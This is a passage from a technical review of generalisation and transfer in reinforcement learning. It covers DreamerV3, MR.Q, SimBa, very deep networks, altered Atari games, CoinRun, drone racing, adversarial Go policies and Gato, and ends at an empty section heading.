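Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested their agent DreamerV3 on over 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft. They used the same learning settings for every task but trained new weights for each. These tasks vary much more than Atari games alone, which share a screen format and a joystick.

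DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action. An encoder compresses each observation into a code. From the codes and actions so far, the model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the original observation. A critic network estimates the value of each situation, and an actor network chooses actions without searching ahead. Both learn mainly from imagined sequences of about 16 steps that the world model generates, so they train on far more experience than the agent collects from the real environment.

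Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's has to reproduce even irrelevant details, such as the changing wallpaper in the corridor example. Still, the agent's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on letting rewards and values shape the codes. This is probably because every observation gives the model something to learn from, even when rewards are rare.

Tasks also differ greatly in the size of their rewards. Suppose two games are identical except that a success gives 1 point in game A and 1,000 points in game B. An agent that initially predicts 0 and trains on the squared error makes an error of 1 in game A and 1,000 in game B. Its updates are proportional to the error, so they are 1,000 times larger in game B. A learning rate that works in game A would probably make training collapse in game B.

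DreamerV3 instead predicts probabilities for a fixed set of reward levels, which lie close together near zero and further apart for large values. The levels come from the formula

symexp(x) = sign(x) · (e^|x| − 1)

for evenly spaced values of x from −20 to 20. If the spacing were 1, the levels from zero upwards would be 0, 1.7, 6.4, 19, 54, 147, 402, 1,096 and so on. The training target splits its weight between the two levels on either side of the actual reward, so that their average is correct. In game A, the target is 0.42 on level 0 and 0.58 on level 1.7. In game B, it is 0.14 on level 402 and 0.86 on level 1,096. Training now corrects errors in probabilities, which can never exceed 1, so the updates are of similar size in both games. The critic predicts returns (the sums of rewards that follow) in the same way.

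The actor needs a further adjustment, because it learns from the difference between the return R and the critic's estimate v. DreamerV3 uses

(R − v) / max(1, S)

where S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. If most attempts bring between 0 and 5 successes, S is about 5 in game A and 5,000 in game B. An action that leads to one more success than expected then gives 1/5 = 0.2 in game A and 1,000/5,000 = 0.2 in game B. The actor also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and this scaling gives the bonus the same influence in both games. The divisor never falls below 1. If rewards were so rare that S was 0.01, dividing by it would magnify random errors a hundredfold.

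DreamerV3 applies the reverse formula, symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), to observations that are lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint speeds. This turns a reading of 10,000 into 9.2 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged, at 0.095.

The world model's codes also need to be easy to predict while keeping enough detail. Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different balance between these goals for visually complex 3D scenes than for simple games in which a single pixel can matter. DreamerV3 stops training the codes to be more predictable once the mismatch between predicted and actual codes falls below a fixed threshold. In tests on 14 tasks, this part of the design made the largest difference of all these techniques, but each technique was essential on some tasks and had little effect on others.

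### DreamerV3's results and what its developers chose for each domain

DreamerV3 outscored MuZero on Atari overall and matched or beat specialised methods on most of the other benchmarks. EfficientZero remained ahead on the Atari test limited to 100,000 steps per game, though it used a different version of the environment. DreamerV3 also didn't beat MuZero in every Atari game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists DreamerV3 scores of 384 in Breakout, against MuZero's 799, but 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, against MuZero's 0.

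In Minecraft, the agent had to collect or make a sequence of 12 items ending with a diamond, in a new random world each time. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples. None of the three other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tried found any. Even by the end of training, only about one episode in 250 produced a diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded play.

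"A single configuration" leaves several choices to the developers:

- They used convolutional layers for pictures and ordinary fully connected layers for lists of numbers.
- They set how often the agent retrains on old experience to suit each benchmark's budget. The 2023 version lists a ratio of 32 for Atari and 1,024 for a collection of small diagnostic tasks.
- In that version, they also used a network of 12 million weights for simulated robots and 200 million elsewhere. They report that the smaller network did just as well on the robots and ran faster.
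- For Minecraft, they reduced the controls to 25 actions and made blocks break within a few steps.

The last change was essential to learning the task, because it removed an obstacle that the recipe could not have overcome on its own. Breaking a block normally means holding the mouse button down for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent that picked one of 25 actions at random would have less than a 10⁻⁵⁵⁹ chance of pressing the right button 400 times in a row.

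### MR.Q and DreamerV3 on four benchmarks

Moving a learning recipe between domains normally takes a lot of retuning. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares the published settings of Rainbow, a common Atari agent, and TD3, a common agent for simulated robots. TD3's learning rate is 16 times higher than Rainbow's, and TD3 updates the copy of the network that provides its training targets on a timescale about 40 times shorter.

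MR.Q is an agent designed to test whether an agent can get the benefits of a world model without training on experience simulated by one. It trains an encoder to predict the reward, the encoding of the next observation and whether the episode will end. A standard policy and value function then learn from these encodings. The encodings have the same format for every task, so the rest of the agent can use the same settings throughout. MR.Q still uses different encoders for images and lists of numbers.

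They trained MR.Q and several other agents on four benchmarks, with 118 environments altogether.

| Benchmark | Environments | Best agent tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gym: walking robots, from sensor readings | 5 | TD7, slightly ahead of MR.Q |
| DeepMind Control Suite, from sensor readings | 28 | MR.Q |
| DeepMind Control Suite, from images | 28 | MR.Q |
| Atari | 57 | DreamerV3, ahead of MR.Q |

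DreamerV3 scored highest on Atari, with 40 times as many weights as MR.Q. It did worse than TD3 on the walking robots and failed to learn the control suite's Dog and Humanoid tasks, in which the agent controls a body with many joints. Hafner and colleagues had not included those bodies in their own 20 control tasks. DreamerV3 might learn these tasks with more experience, since 500,000 steps was a small budget for them. Even so, a recipe that had worked on over 150 tasks without retuning failed on new tasks from a benchmark it had already been tested on.

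The leading agent on Gym did not lead on the control suite, even though both use the same physics simulator and contain similar robots. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as a lack of positive transfer between benchmarks. They also say that MR.Q is not equipped for games where rewards are very hard to find, or for tasks where the agent must remember information missing from the current observation.

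### Replacing Atari's hand-set parts

The experiments with DreamerV3 and MR.Q show how widely a recipe works, but do not isolate the effect of the assumptions built into it. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues tested this effect directly in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They took A2C, a standard agent, and replaced components that researchers had set by hand for Atari with ones that adapt during training. They then put the hand-set components back one at a time to find out what each contributed.

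| Hand-set component | Adaptive replacement | Better on Atari |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 | Rescaling values by their running average and spread | Hand-set, clearly |
| Fixed discount | Discount that changes during training | Adaptive, slightly |
| Repeating every action four times | Agent chooses how long to repeat each action | Hand-set, slightly |
| Small grey pictures in stacks of four | Full-size colour pictures and a recurrent memory | Adaptive |

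The rescaling method, PopArt, keeps the network's output n in a steady range and computes the value as μ + σn, where μ is the running average of returns and σ is their spread. For example, with μ = 0 and σ = 10, an output of 5 means a value of 50. If rewards grow and σ rises to 25, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the output becomes 2 and the value remains 50. OpenAI's surgery on its Dota 2 agent also changed the weights while preserving the predictions.

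Hessel and colleagues next moved both versions of the agent to 28 simulated-robot tasks without further tuning. They removed the convolutional layers, because the observations were not pictures, and changed the output to suit continuous movements. The adaptive agent scored much higher on average than the other version and was rarely worse. Overall, it beat an agent that other researchers had tuned specifically for these tasks, although the tuned agent did better on a few.

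This is the clearest evidence so far that assumptions suited to one domain can limit how well a recipe transfers to others. Most of the components concern rewards, timing and inputs rather than the layers of the network, so the experiment is weaker evidence about network architecture itself. It also changed all the components together when it moved to robots, so it cannot show which one caused the problem. Limiting the rewards did not distort them, since rewards in these tasks already lie between 0 and 1. Repeating every action four times seems a more likely cause of trouble for a robot that has to keep its balance.

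Limiting rewards improves performance on Atari, which also shows that removing built-in assumptions can make an agent worse. Hessel and colleagues suspect that the limit both controls the scale of rewards and makes the problem easier to learn, because the agent counts rewards instead of adding them up. In Centipede, however, the limit left the agent stuck with a poor strategy, and PopArt did much better.

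### Why bigger networks used to make agents worse

Language and image models improved greatly as developers made them larger, but reinforcement-learning agents often did not. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) widened the plain network in SAC, a common algorithm for controlling robots, from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, and SAC's scores on three humanoid tasks fell.

Researchers have several explanations, which may all be partly right. A reinforcement-learning agent often trains towards its own changing estimates, as in the corridor example, whereas the labels in image recognition stay fixed throughout training. A large network can fit errors in these estimates closely and then spread them to other positions. The data also change as the agent improves, and a network that has adapted too closely to early, poor play may lose its ability to learn from later play. Some large networks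 also leave much of their capacity unused. Finally, rewards contain little information, so a single success after hundreds of steps gives little guidance for adjusting millions of weights.

In 2018, Lasse Espeholt and colleagues at DeepMind tested IMPALA, an agent that learns from images, with a shallow network of the older Atari type and with a deeper one that had 15 convolutional layers and residual connections. When they trained a separate agent for each Atari game, the deeper network roughly doubled the median human-normalised score. Many researchers adopted it, and Hafner and colleagues used it in the agents they compared with DreamerV3 because it had worked better than the alternatives.

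SimBa extends this approach to agents that learn from lists of numbers. It makes three changes to a plain network:

- It subtracts each input's running average and divides by its spread, so a sensor with large readings does not dominate the others.
- It arranges its layers in residual blocks.
- It normalises the signals inside the blocks and again before the output, which keeps the action and value predictions on a steady scale.

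On difficult humanoid and dog tasks with a maximum return of 1,000, residual connections alone raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation alone raised it by 150, and the full design raised it by 550. With the full design, SAC kept improving as the network grew to 17 million weights, and it matched or beat the leading methods of the time across 51 tasks. The design also improved the results of several other learning algorithms.

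Lee and colleagues argue that SimBa works because it favours simple solutions. They measured how quickly an untrained network's output changes as its inputs change, and found that SimBa's output was the smoothest of the four designs they compared. The designs with smoother outputs also improved more when made larger. This fits their explanation, but four designs are too few to rule out other explanations, especially since normalisation also makes training more stable.

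One of the other designs came from BRO ("bigger, regularised, optimistic"), a 2024 agent from Michal Nauman and colleagues. BRO enlarges the critic but also changes how the agent explores and periodically resets its network, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of the architecture. Lee and colleagues put BRO's network into ordinary SAC with the same input scaling as SimBa. The network also improved with size, though less than SimBa did. SimbaV2, their 2025 successor to SimBa, goes further by holding the overall size of the weights and internal signals constant throughout training.

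Replacing part of a network can also change several things at once. In 2024, Johan Obando-Ceron and colleagues replaced a layer in Atari agents with a mixture of experts, a set of subnetworks that share the work. Adding experts improved scores, whereas widening the ordinary layer did not. Later that year, Ghada Sokar and colleagues found that a single large expert kept the gains. Most of the improvement came from the mixture-of-experts version keeping the output of the convolutional layers as separate items, whereas the older agents had flattened it into one long list.

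### When depth helps

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) obtained much larger gains by adding layers, but only with certain learning algorithms. They note that agents learning from lists of numbers typically use two to five layers. Their own networks have up to 1,024, with residual connections and layer normalisation to keep training stable.

Their agent learns to reach a given goal, such as a place in a maze, without rewards. Its critic converts the current situation and action into one list of numbers and a possible future state into another. Training moves the two lists closer together if they came from the same attempt and further apart if they came from different ones. The distance between them then indicates how easily the agent can reach that state. Deciding whether two lists came from the same attempt is a classification problem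 with known answers, so the critic does not have to train towards its own earlier estimates.

Wang and colleagues measured how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Networks of up to 64 layers did 2 to 5 times better than four-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, over 20 times better in some long mazes, and over 50 times better on some humanoid tasks. The largest ratios partly reflect how badly the four-layer networks did. An agent that went from 2 steps near the goal to 100 would have improved fiftyfold but would still spend 90% of its time away from the goal.

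Depth also changed how the agents behaved. A humanoid with a four-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over it. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, which was 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. Doubling the depth of a four-layer network worked better than making it eight times wider.

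A deeper agent may do better because its network can represent better solutions or because it collects more useful experience. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect all the data and trained both a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. The deep network therefore needed good data, and part of its advantage in ordinary training came from collecting that data itself.

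With SAC and TD3, which do train towards their own estimates, adding layers beyond four either did not improve performance or made it worse. Depth also helped little when the contrastive agent learned from a fixed set of recorded data. These results are evidence against treating architecture as a separate cause of poor performance. A researcher who tested 64-layer networks only with SAC would have concluded that depth is useless, and an automated search that trained every candidate with SAC would probably have rejected the networks that worked best here.

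### Tuning on the test

All these experiments train new weights for each task or compare networks within a task, so they provide little evidence about policy transfer. Wang and colleagues did test agents on longer routes than those in training, and deeper networks performed better, but the routes were in the same maze.

A benchmark can overstate how well a recipe transfers if researchers developed the recipe on it. Suppose 20 versions of a recipe would all average 100 points over a very large collection of games, but their averages on one benchmark vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 20 will score about 109 on that benchmark on average, but its expected score on new games is still 100. In practice, the chosen version may also have real strengths that help only on that benchmark.

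MR.Q, for example, predicts a probability for each of several reward levels, as DreamerV3 does. When Fujimoto and colleagues replaced this with an ordinary squared-error loss, MR.Q's score on the walking robots rose slightly, by 0.10 on a scale where TD3 scores 1, but its Atari score fell by 0.79 on a scale where human level is 1. A researcher who tuned only on the robots might well have removed a component that is important for Atari.

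Testing on many tasks only partly solves this problem, because many of the tasks overlap. The DreamerV3 benchmarks contain 193 tasks, but 26 are Atari games that appear again with less training data, and 20 are robot tasks that appear once with sensor readings and once with images. The Atari games also all come from one console.

Bellemare and colleagues' original procedure addresses this more directly, because it allows tuning on a few games and then a single test on the rest. Hessel and colleagues did something similar when they chose their settings on Atari and used them unchanged on robots. Minecraft was nearly such a test for DreamerV3. Each run took nine days, which made extensive tuning impractical, so Hafner and colleagues used their default settings. But they adapted the game's controls and how fast blocks break, and adapting a task to suit a recipe can hide the same weaknesses as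 tuning the recipe.

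## Tests of trained agents on altered and unseen tasks

An agent that has mastered a game may fail when someone changes a colour or removes the enemies. Tests of policy transfer measure how well a trained agent performs after such changes.

An agent may score poorly on an altered task for several reasons. The network's architecture may not allow a policy that works in both the original and altered versions. The training data may have been so narrow that a policy tied to one version earned as much reward as a broader one. Or the agent may have learned to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, either because pursuing it raised the score or because it always coincided with the intended goal during training. To separate these causes, researchers have to change the network while keeping the training data fixed, or change the data while keeping the network fixed.

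### Atari's original game modes

Many Atari cartridges came with switches that selected other versions of the game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN agents on the default version of four games for 50 million frames and then tested them on other versions. They compared these agents with ones trained from scratch on each new version for the same number of frames.

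| New version | Trained on default only | Same, with regularisation | From scratch | Regularised, then trained on new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 1,034 |
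| Hero, start at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 4,105 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken up the screen across lanes of traffic. DQN scored 31.4 on the default version, but about half that when some cars sped up and slowed down. With more and faster vehicles, it scored 0.2, whereas an agent that always moved up would have scored 5.0.

On the two hardest versions of Freeway, scores rose early in training and then fell as the agent continued to train on the default game. The network was the same throughout, so it could represent a policy that transferred better than the final one. This suggests that the decline came from narrow training rather than the architecture.

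Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Farebrother and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights. This helped in Freeway but not in Breakout. They tuned the strength of both methods on Freeway, so the gains there may overstate how well the methods work in general. Regularisation also lowered the score on the default version of Freeway from 31.4 to 25.9.

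The benefit was larger when the agent could keep learning. After 50 million more frames on the harder Freeway version, the regularised agent scored 25.4, while an agent trained only on that version for 100 million frames scored 7.5. Part of this advantage may come from a habit of moving up, which helps when rewards are rare. In Hero, training on the new version for 100 million frames worked better than transfer and gave a score of 5,027.

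Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, extended the test to all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They trained an expert on each version for 200 million steps and reported the other agents' scores as a percentage of the expert's. Agents trained on the default game often kept a substantial part of their skill on the other versions, though the amount varied widely.

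The effect of combined changes often differed from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if faster bombs alone lowered an agent's score by 200 points and invisible invaders alone lowered it by 300, the sum would be a loss of 500. Rusu and colleagues found statistically significant departures from such sums in all three games. Testing one change at a time can therefore mislead researchers about how an agent will handle several at once.

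In most versions, 10 million steps of further training gave better results than no further training or 10 million steps of training from scratch. The default game was often not the best starting point. When Rusu and colleagues picked at random among the three most suitable experts from other versions, the median score was over 40% of the local expert's in every game. But finding those three experts requires some play in the new version.

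A few transferred agents scored above 100%. In Timed Breakout, the ball behaves as in the default game, but the screen shows a clock instead of the score. Agents trained on the default game beat the experts there, which mainly shows that the experts had learned Timed Breakout badly.

### Moving layers between games

A network can reuse less of what it has learned across different games than across versions of one game. In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) copied the first two or four layers of a trained five-layer network into a new network and gave the remaining layers random weights. They then trained the new network on Berzerk, Krull or River Raid, either freezing the copied layers or continuing to train them.

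The effect of transplanting layers depended heavily on the new game. In Berzerk, transplanted layers made almost no difference to learning, whether they came from a Krull agent or from one that already played Berzerk well. In Krull, they usually led to faster learning and higher scores, and two layers from a Berzerk agent helped.

In River Raid, freezing layers always made the agent worse, even when Tyo and Lipton moved four layers from a good River Raid agent into a new agent for the same game. Only the last layer had to learn, and the original agent's weights for that layer would have worked, but training did not find suitable weights. Training can therefore fail even when the architecture can represent a good policy, and a failed transfer does not prove that the old layers contain nothing useful. The experiment covered only three games, with three runs per condition, so it is weak evidence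 of how often transfer helps.

### Simplified games

People also do worse when a game gets harder, so a lower score on a harder version does not necessarily mean that an agent understands the game poorly. HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games, includes many changes that should make a game easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* to test agents trained only on the original games. The table gives scores for PPO and IMPALA, which uses a deeper network than the older Atari agents.

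| Change | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |

About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of them, and the other deep-learning agents did worse.

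This difference exaggerates how often agents fail, since Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. The people could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed, so the human scores reflect learning efficiency as well as transfer.

The failures have different causes. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach a joey at the top of the screen but also earns points for punching enemies. The agents learned to prefer punching, so removing the enemies removed their main source of points. The scoring encouraged this behaviour and would have done the same with a better network. In Boxing, the player was the same colour in every training game, so the agents did not need to learn to recognise it in any other colour.

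In Pong, an agent can use a less obvious shortcut. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the agent can infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. Only changing the opponent's behaviour reveals how much the agent depends on the opponent's paddle.

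Blüml and colleagues conclude that architecture affects adaptability more than the learning algorithm does. Their comparison of IMPALA with the other agents is weak evidence for this, because IMPALA also uses a different algorithm. The paper also gives two descriptions of PPO's network, the older Atari network in the main text and an IMPALA-style one in the appendix. If the appendix is right, PPO failed badly despite having the deeper network.

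A clearer comparison comes from agents that receive the positions and types of objects instead of pixels. Like the pixel-based agent, they learned with PPO, and changes of colour hardly affected them. Most still failed when the gameplay changed, so receiving objects as input did not prevent them from learning the wrong strategy. The best, SCoBots, which uses decision trees, lost about 20% of its score overall.

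Training on the altered game is another way to separate the causes. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the altered games, reports that PPO agents trained on a one-armed version of Boxing reached scores comparable to those in the original. The network could learn the altered game, so the poor transfer came from its training on the original.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games to run on graphics processors and tested PPO on 15 of them. Its score fell under most changes to the games, including simplifications. Training for 100 million steps now takes under an hour on one processor, which makes it practical to vary colours and rules throughout training. Delfosse and colleagues suggest this variation as a remedy, and it would also directly test whether narrow training data causes the drops in score.

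### How many levels are enough

A program that generates levels can vary a game far more than a few switches can. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels in which the agent has to reach a coin. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones from the same generator. The gap between its training and test scores measures how much it has overfitted.

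The experiment used nine training sets of different sizes and trained an agent on each for 256 million steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially. A noticeable gap between training and test performance remained even at 16,000 levels, the largest fixed set. One agent had an unlimited supply of levels and encountered about 2 million, so nearly every level it played was new.

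In 2020, Karl Cobbe and colleagues extended the design to Procgen, a collection of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, adding training levels eventually raised scores on both.

CoinRun also provides a fair test of architecture, because the researchers could train different networks on the same levels for the same amount of time. The IMPALA network generalised better than the older Atari network, so architecture affects how well a policy transfers, at least between levels of one game. Regularisation also improved generalisation. Both networks overfitted when they were trained on few levels.

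Training on more levels does not help if they all share the same misleading feature. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to run to the right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 study, trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles well but pursued the wrong goal. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem without changing the network or the reward.

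### What generality costs in drone racing

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, measured the benefit of varied training and the resulting loss of speed. They trained drones in simulation to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The agent receives the drone's motion and the positions of the next two gates, and controls the drone's thrust and rotation.

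Specialists trained on a single track completed none of the unseen tracks, while a generalist trained on many generated tracks completed 69.8% of them. The specialists' observations included the upcoming gates, so they had the information they needed.

Two tests suggest that the specialists had memorised a path. Green and colleagues added a gate to a figure-of-eight track, exactly on the route the specialist already flew. The drone passed through the new gate and then crashed. On a different track, another specialist turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction its training track had required.

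The generalist also flew four human-designed tracks that it had not trained on. The table compares its simulated lap times with those of specialists on their own tracks.

| Track | Specialist | Generalist | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure8 | 2.55 s | 2.94 s | 15% |
| BigS | 4.10 s | 4.51 s | 10% |
| Kidney | 2.34 s | 3.20 s | 37% |
| SplitS | 4.70 s | 5.14 s | 9% |

On average, the generalist's laps take about 18% longer than the specialist's. Green and colleagues report 14.5% because they divide the difference by the generalist's time rather than the specialist's. The same generalist completed all four tracks with a real drone, and its laps were about 7% longer than in simulation.

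A user who cares about only one track can train the generalist further on it. With this extra training, the generalist matched or beat the specialist's lap times after an average of 23% as many training iterations as the specialist. That figure excludes the generalist's original training. If the original training took ten times as many iterations as one specialist, reusing the generalist would reduce total training from the thirteenth track onwards, since 10 / (1 − 0.23) ≈ 13. The adapted agent might also become worse at other tracks.

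Green and colleagues then changed parts of the training process. They scored each agent by its success rate divided by its lap time.

- Placing gates at random, instead of along a smooth curve that a drone could fly, cut the score from 0.165 to 0.081.
- Replacing a track once the agent stopped improving on it raised the score by about 10%, compared with keeping the same tracks. Replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3%.
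- Giving the network a recurrent memory lowered the score by 13%.

The choice of training tracks had a much larger effect than this change of architecture. But memory may have helped little because the observations already contained most of what the agent needed. The study also did not test moving gates, new obstacles or very different kinds of track.

### Unusual strategies in Go

Self-play gives an agent a huge variety of positions to learn from, but they are positions the agent itself tends to reach. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Those programs won most of their games against KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs could beat them.

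The best-known strategy gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around an opposing group. The attacker then surrounds the ring, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. Amateurs can learn this strategy and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The strategy changes only the opponent's style of play, not the rules or the board.

Later work tried to remove the weakness by changing either the training or the network. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the known attack, but Tom Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that newly trained attackers could still beat the improved program. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining did not make it secure either. Tseng's group also trained a Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network, and it had a similar weakness.

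The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the only cause. Narrow training experience is a more plausible cause, but retraining had limited success, which suggests that adding examples of each known failure is not enough. Go allows so many positions that an attacker can look for another weakness.

### New rules for AlphaZero-style agents

Marcus suspected that a Go program might need retraining from scratch just to play on a different board or to try to lose. McEwan and Thielscher tested similar changes in smaller games in *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*. They used Generalised AlphaZero, which receives a game's rules in a formal language and builds a network to fit them. They copied weights from a network trained on one game into a network for a variant, then continued training.

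Every 50 rounds of training, the agent played 50 games against a conventional tree-search program. The table shows how many rounds the agent needed to reach a chosen number of wins.

| Variant | From scratch | With copied weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connect-5, which requires five in a row | 2,700 | 500 |
| Breakthrough with the goal inverted | 1,500 | 150 |
| Connect-4 with an extra winning pattern | 400 | 150 |
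| Nim with different starting piles | 500 | 300 |

These figures include only practice on the new game. The Breakthrough result shows that an agent can reuse what it learned about winning when the goal changes to losing. Inverting the goal of Connect-4 was harder, and copied weights could slow learning.

McEwan and Thielscher trained one network to imitate experts in several variants, then used it as the starting point for further training. This beat their other transfer methods in 14 of 16 variants. The network typically needed about 150 rounds to learn a variant not among its sources. It still did poorly with inverted goals when the sources included no inverted game. When they included one for Nim, the problem disappeared. Using more experts gave better results even with the same total amount of imitation training.

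Changing the size of the board caused a different problem because it changed the size of the network's input. McEwan and Thielscher had to add new layers to connect the new input to the old network. On Breakthrough boards of 5×6 and 4×7, the agent then did worse than one trained from scratch for several hundred rounds. The architecture was an obstacle here. KataGo's network avoids this problem by accepting boards of different sizes.

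## Single networks trained on many games

To train one set of weights on many games, designers need a format that all the games share. A network that accepts only one size of board, for example, cannot also learn a game with a different board size. Designers have mostly used two shared formats, one that turns everything into a single stream of numbered tokens and another that gives the agent the screen, keyboard and mouse that a person would use.

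### Tokens and screens as common formats

DeepMind's Gato uses a stream of tokens. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for converting each kind of data into tokens.

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Split into common word fragments | 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses and other whole numbers | Kept as they are | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint positions, motor commands and other continuous values | Scaled to between −1 and 1, then sorted into 1,024 equal bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |
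| Pictures | Cut into squares of 16×16 pixels, which a small network turns into lists of numbers | None |

Gato represents a game step with a 64×64-pixel image and a press of button 3 as 18 items in a sequence: 16 squares of the image, a separator, and token 3 for the button press. On a robot arm, a motor command of 0.3 falls in bin 665, because (0.3 + 1) × 512 = 665.6, and becomes token 32,665. When Gato outputs that token, software converts it back to about 0.3 and sends it to the motor. Token 3 can also represent a fragment of text, so the network has to use the surrounding items to determine which kind of output the task needs.

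Gato learns to predict the next token, as a language model does. The error to minimise is

− Σ m · log p(token | everything before it)

where m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. If Gato gives the recorded button press a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. Gato is never asked to predict the pictures. Its window holds 1,024 items, or 56 steps of the example game, although during play an added memory carries over some information from before that.

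The screen-and-keyboard format needs even less work per game, because nobody has to write the equivalent of AlphaZero's 119 chess planes for each new one. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, receives video frames and writes text that software converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. *Lumine* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes an agent that receives five frames a second and outputs six actions per frame, each lasting about 33 milliseconds, for a total of 30 actions a second.

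The disadvantage is that the agent gets only what a player gets. Commercial games rarely give outside software a score or a list of objects, and they run in real time. SIMA 2's developers often had to detect success by reading text off the screen. These limits make reinforcement learning harder, which is one reason many of these agents learned mainly by imitation. Playing this way is also harder than writing code to play, which is how the general-purpose agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) finished Minecraft.

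### Gato

Gato is a transformer with 1.2 billion weights that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captioning and conversation. The simulated control data came from specialist reinforcement-learning agents, recorded while they trained. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes that earned at least 80% of what the specialist could achieve. Gato learned to imitate these recordings and did no reinforcement learning of its own.

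Different tasks can use the same robot and the same kind of observation, so Gato's observations may not show which task it should do. Its designers therefore put part of a recorded episode of the same task before a quarter of the training sequences. In the control tests, they gave Gato a successful demonstration of the task by default.

Gato scored over 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, but the specialists still beat it. On the hardest level of BabyAI, a set of instruction-following puzzles, Gato succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 77% and 90% for two published agents trained on that level alone.

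Reed and colleagues also trained a version on Atari data only, and it beat the human score in 44 games. Training on other tasks as well seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. The tasks may have competed for the network's capacity, or Gato may have trained on too little Atari data. Atari made up about a fifth of its training samples, so a network trained for equally long on Atari alone would train on about five times as many Atari samples.

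Gato needed further training to learn new tasks, because its context window was too short for it to learn them from examples in its input. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that after this training, Gato usually beat a version trained only on the new task. The exception was Boxing, an Atari game.

Training Gato took little compute compared with the landmark agents. It processed 512 sequences of 1,024 items in each of a million training steps, or about 5 × 10¹¹ items. At roughly 6 FLOP per weight per item, the total was 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, around one eighteenth of what OpenAI Five used for weight updates. This total excludes the compute for the specialist agents that produced the data Gato imitated.

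### Multi-game decision transformers

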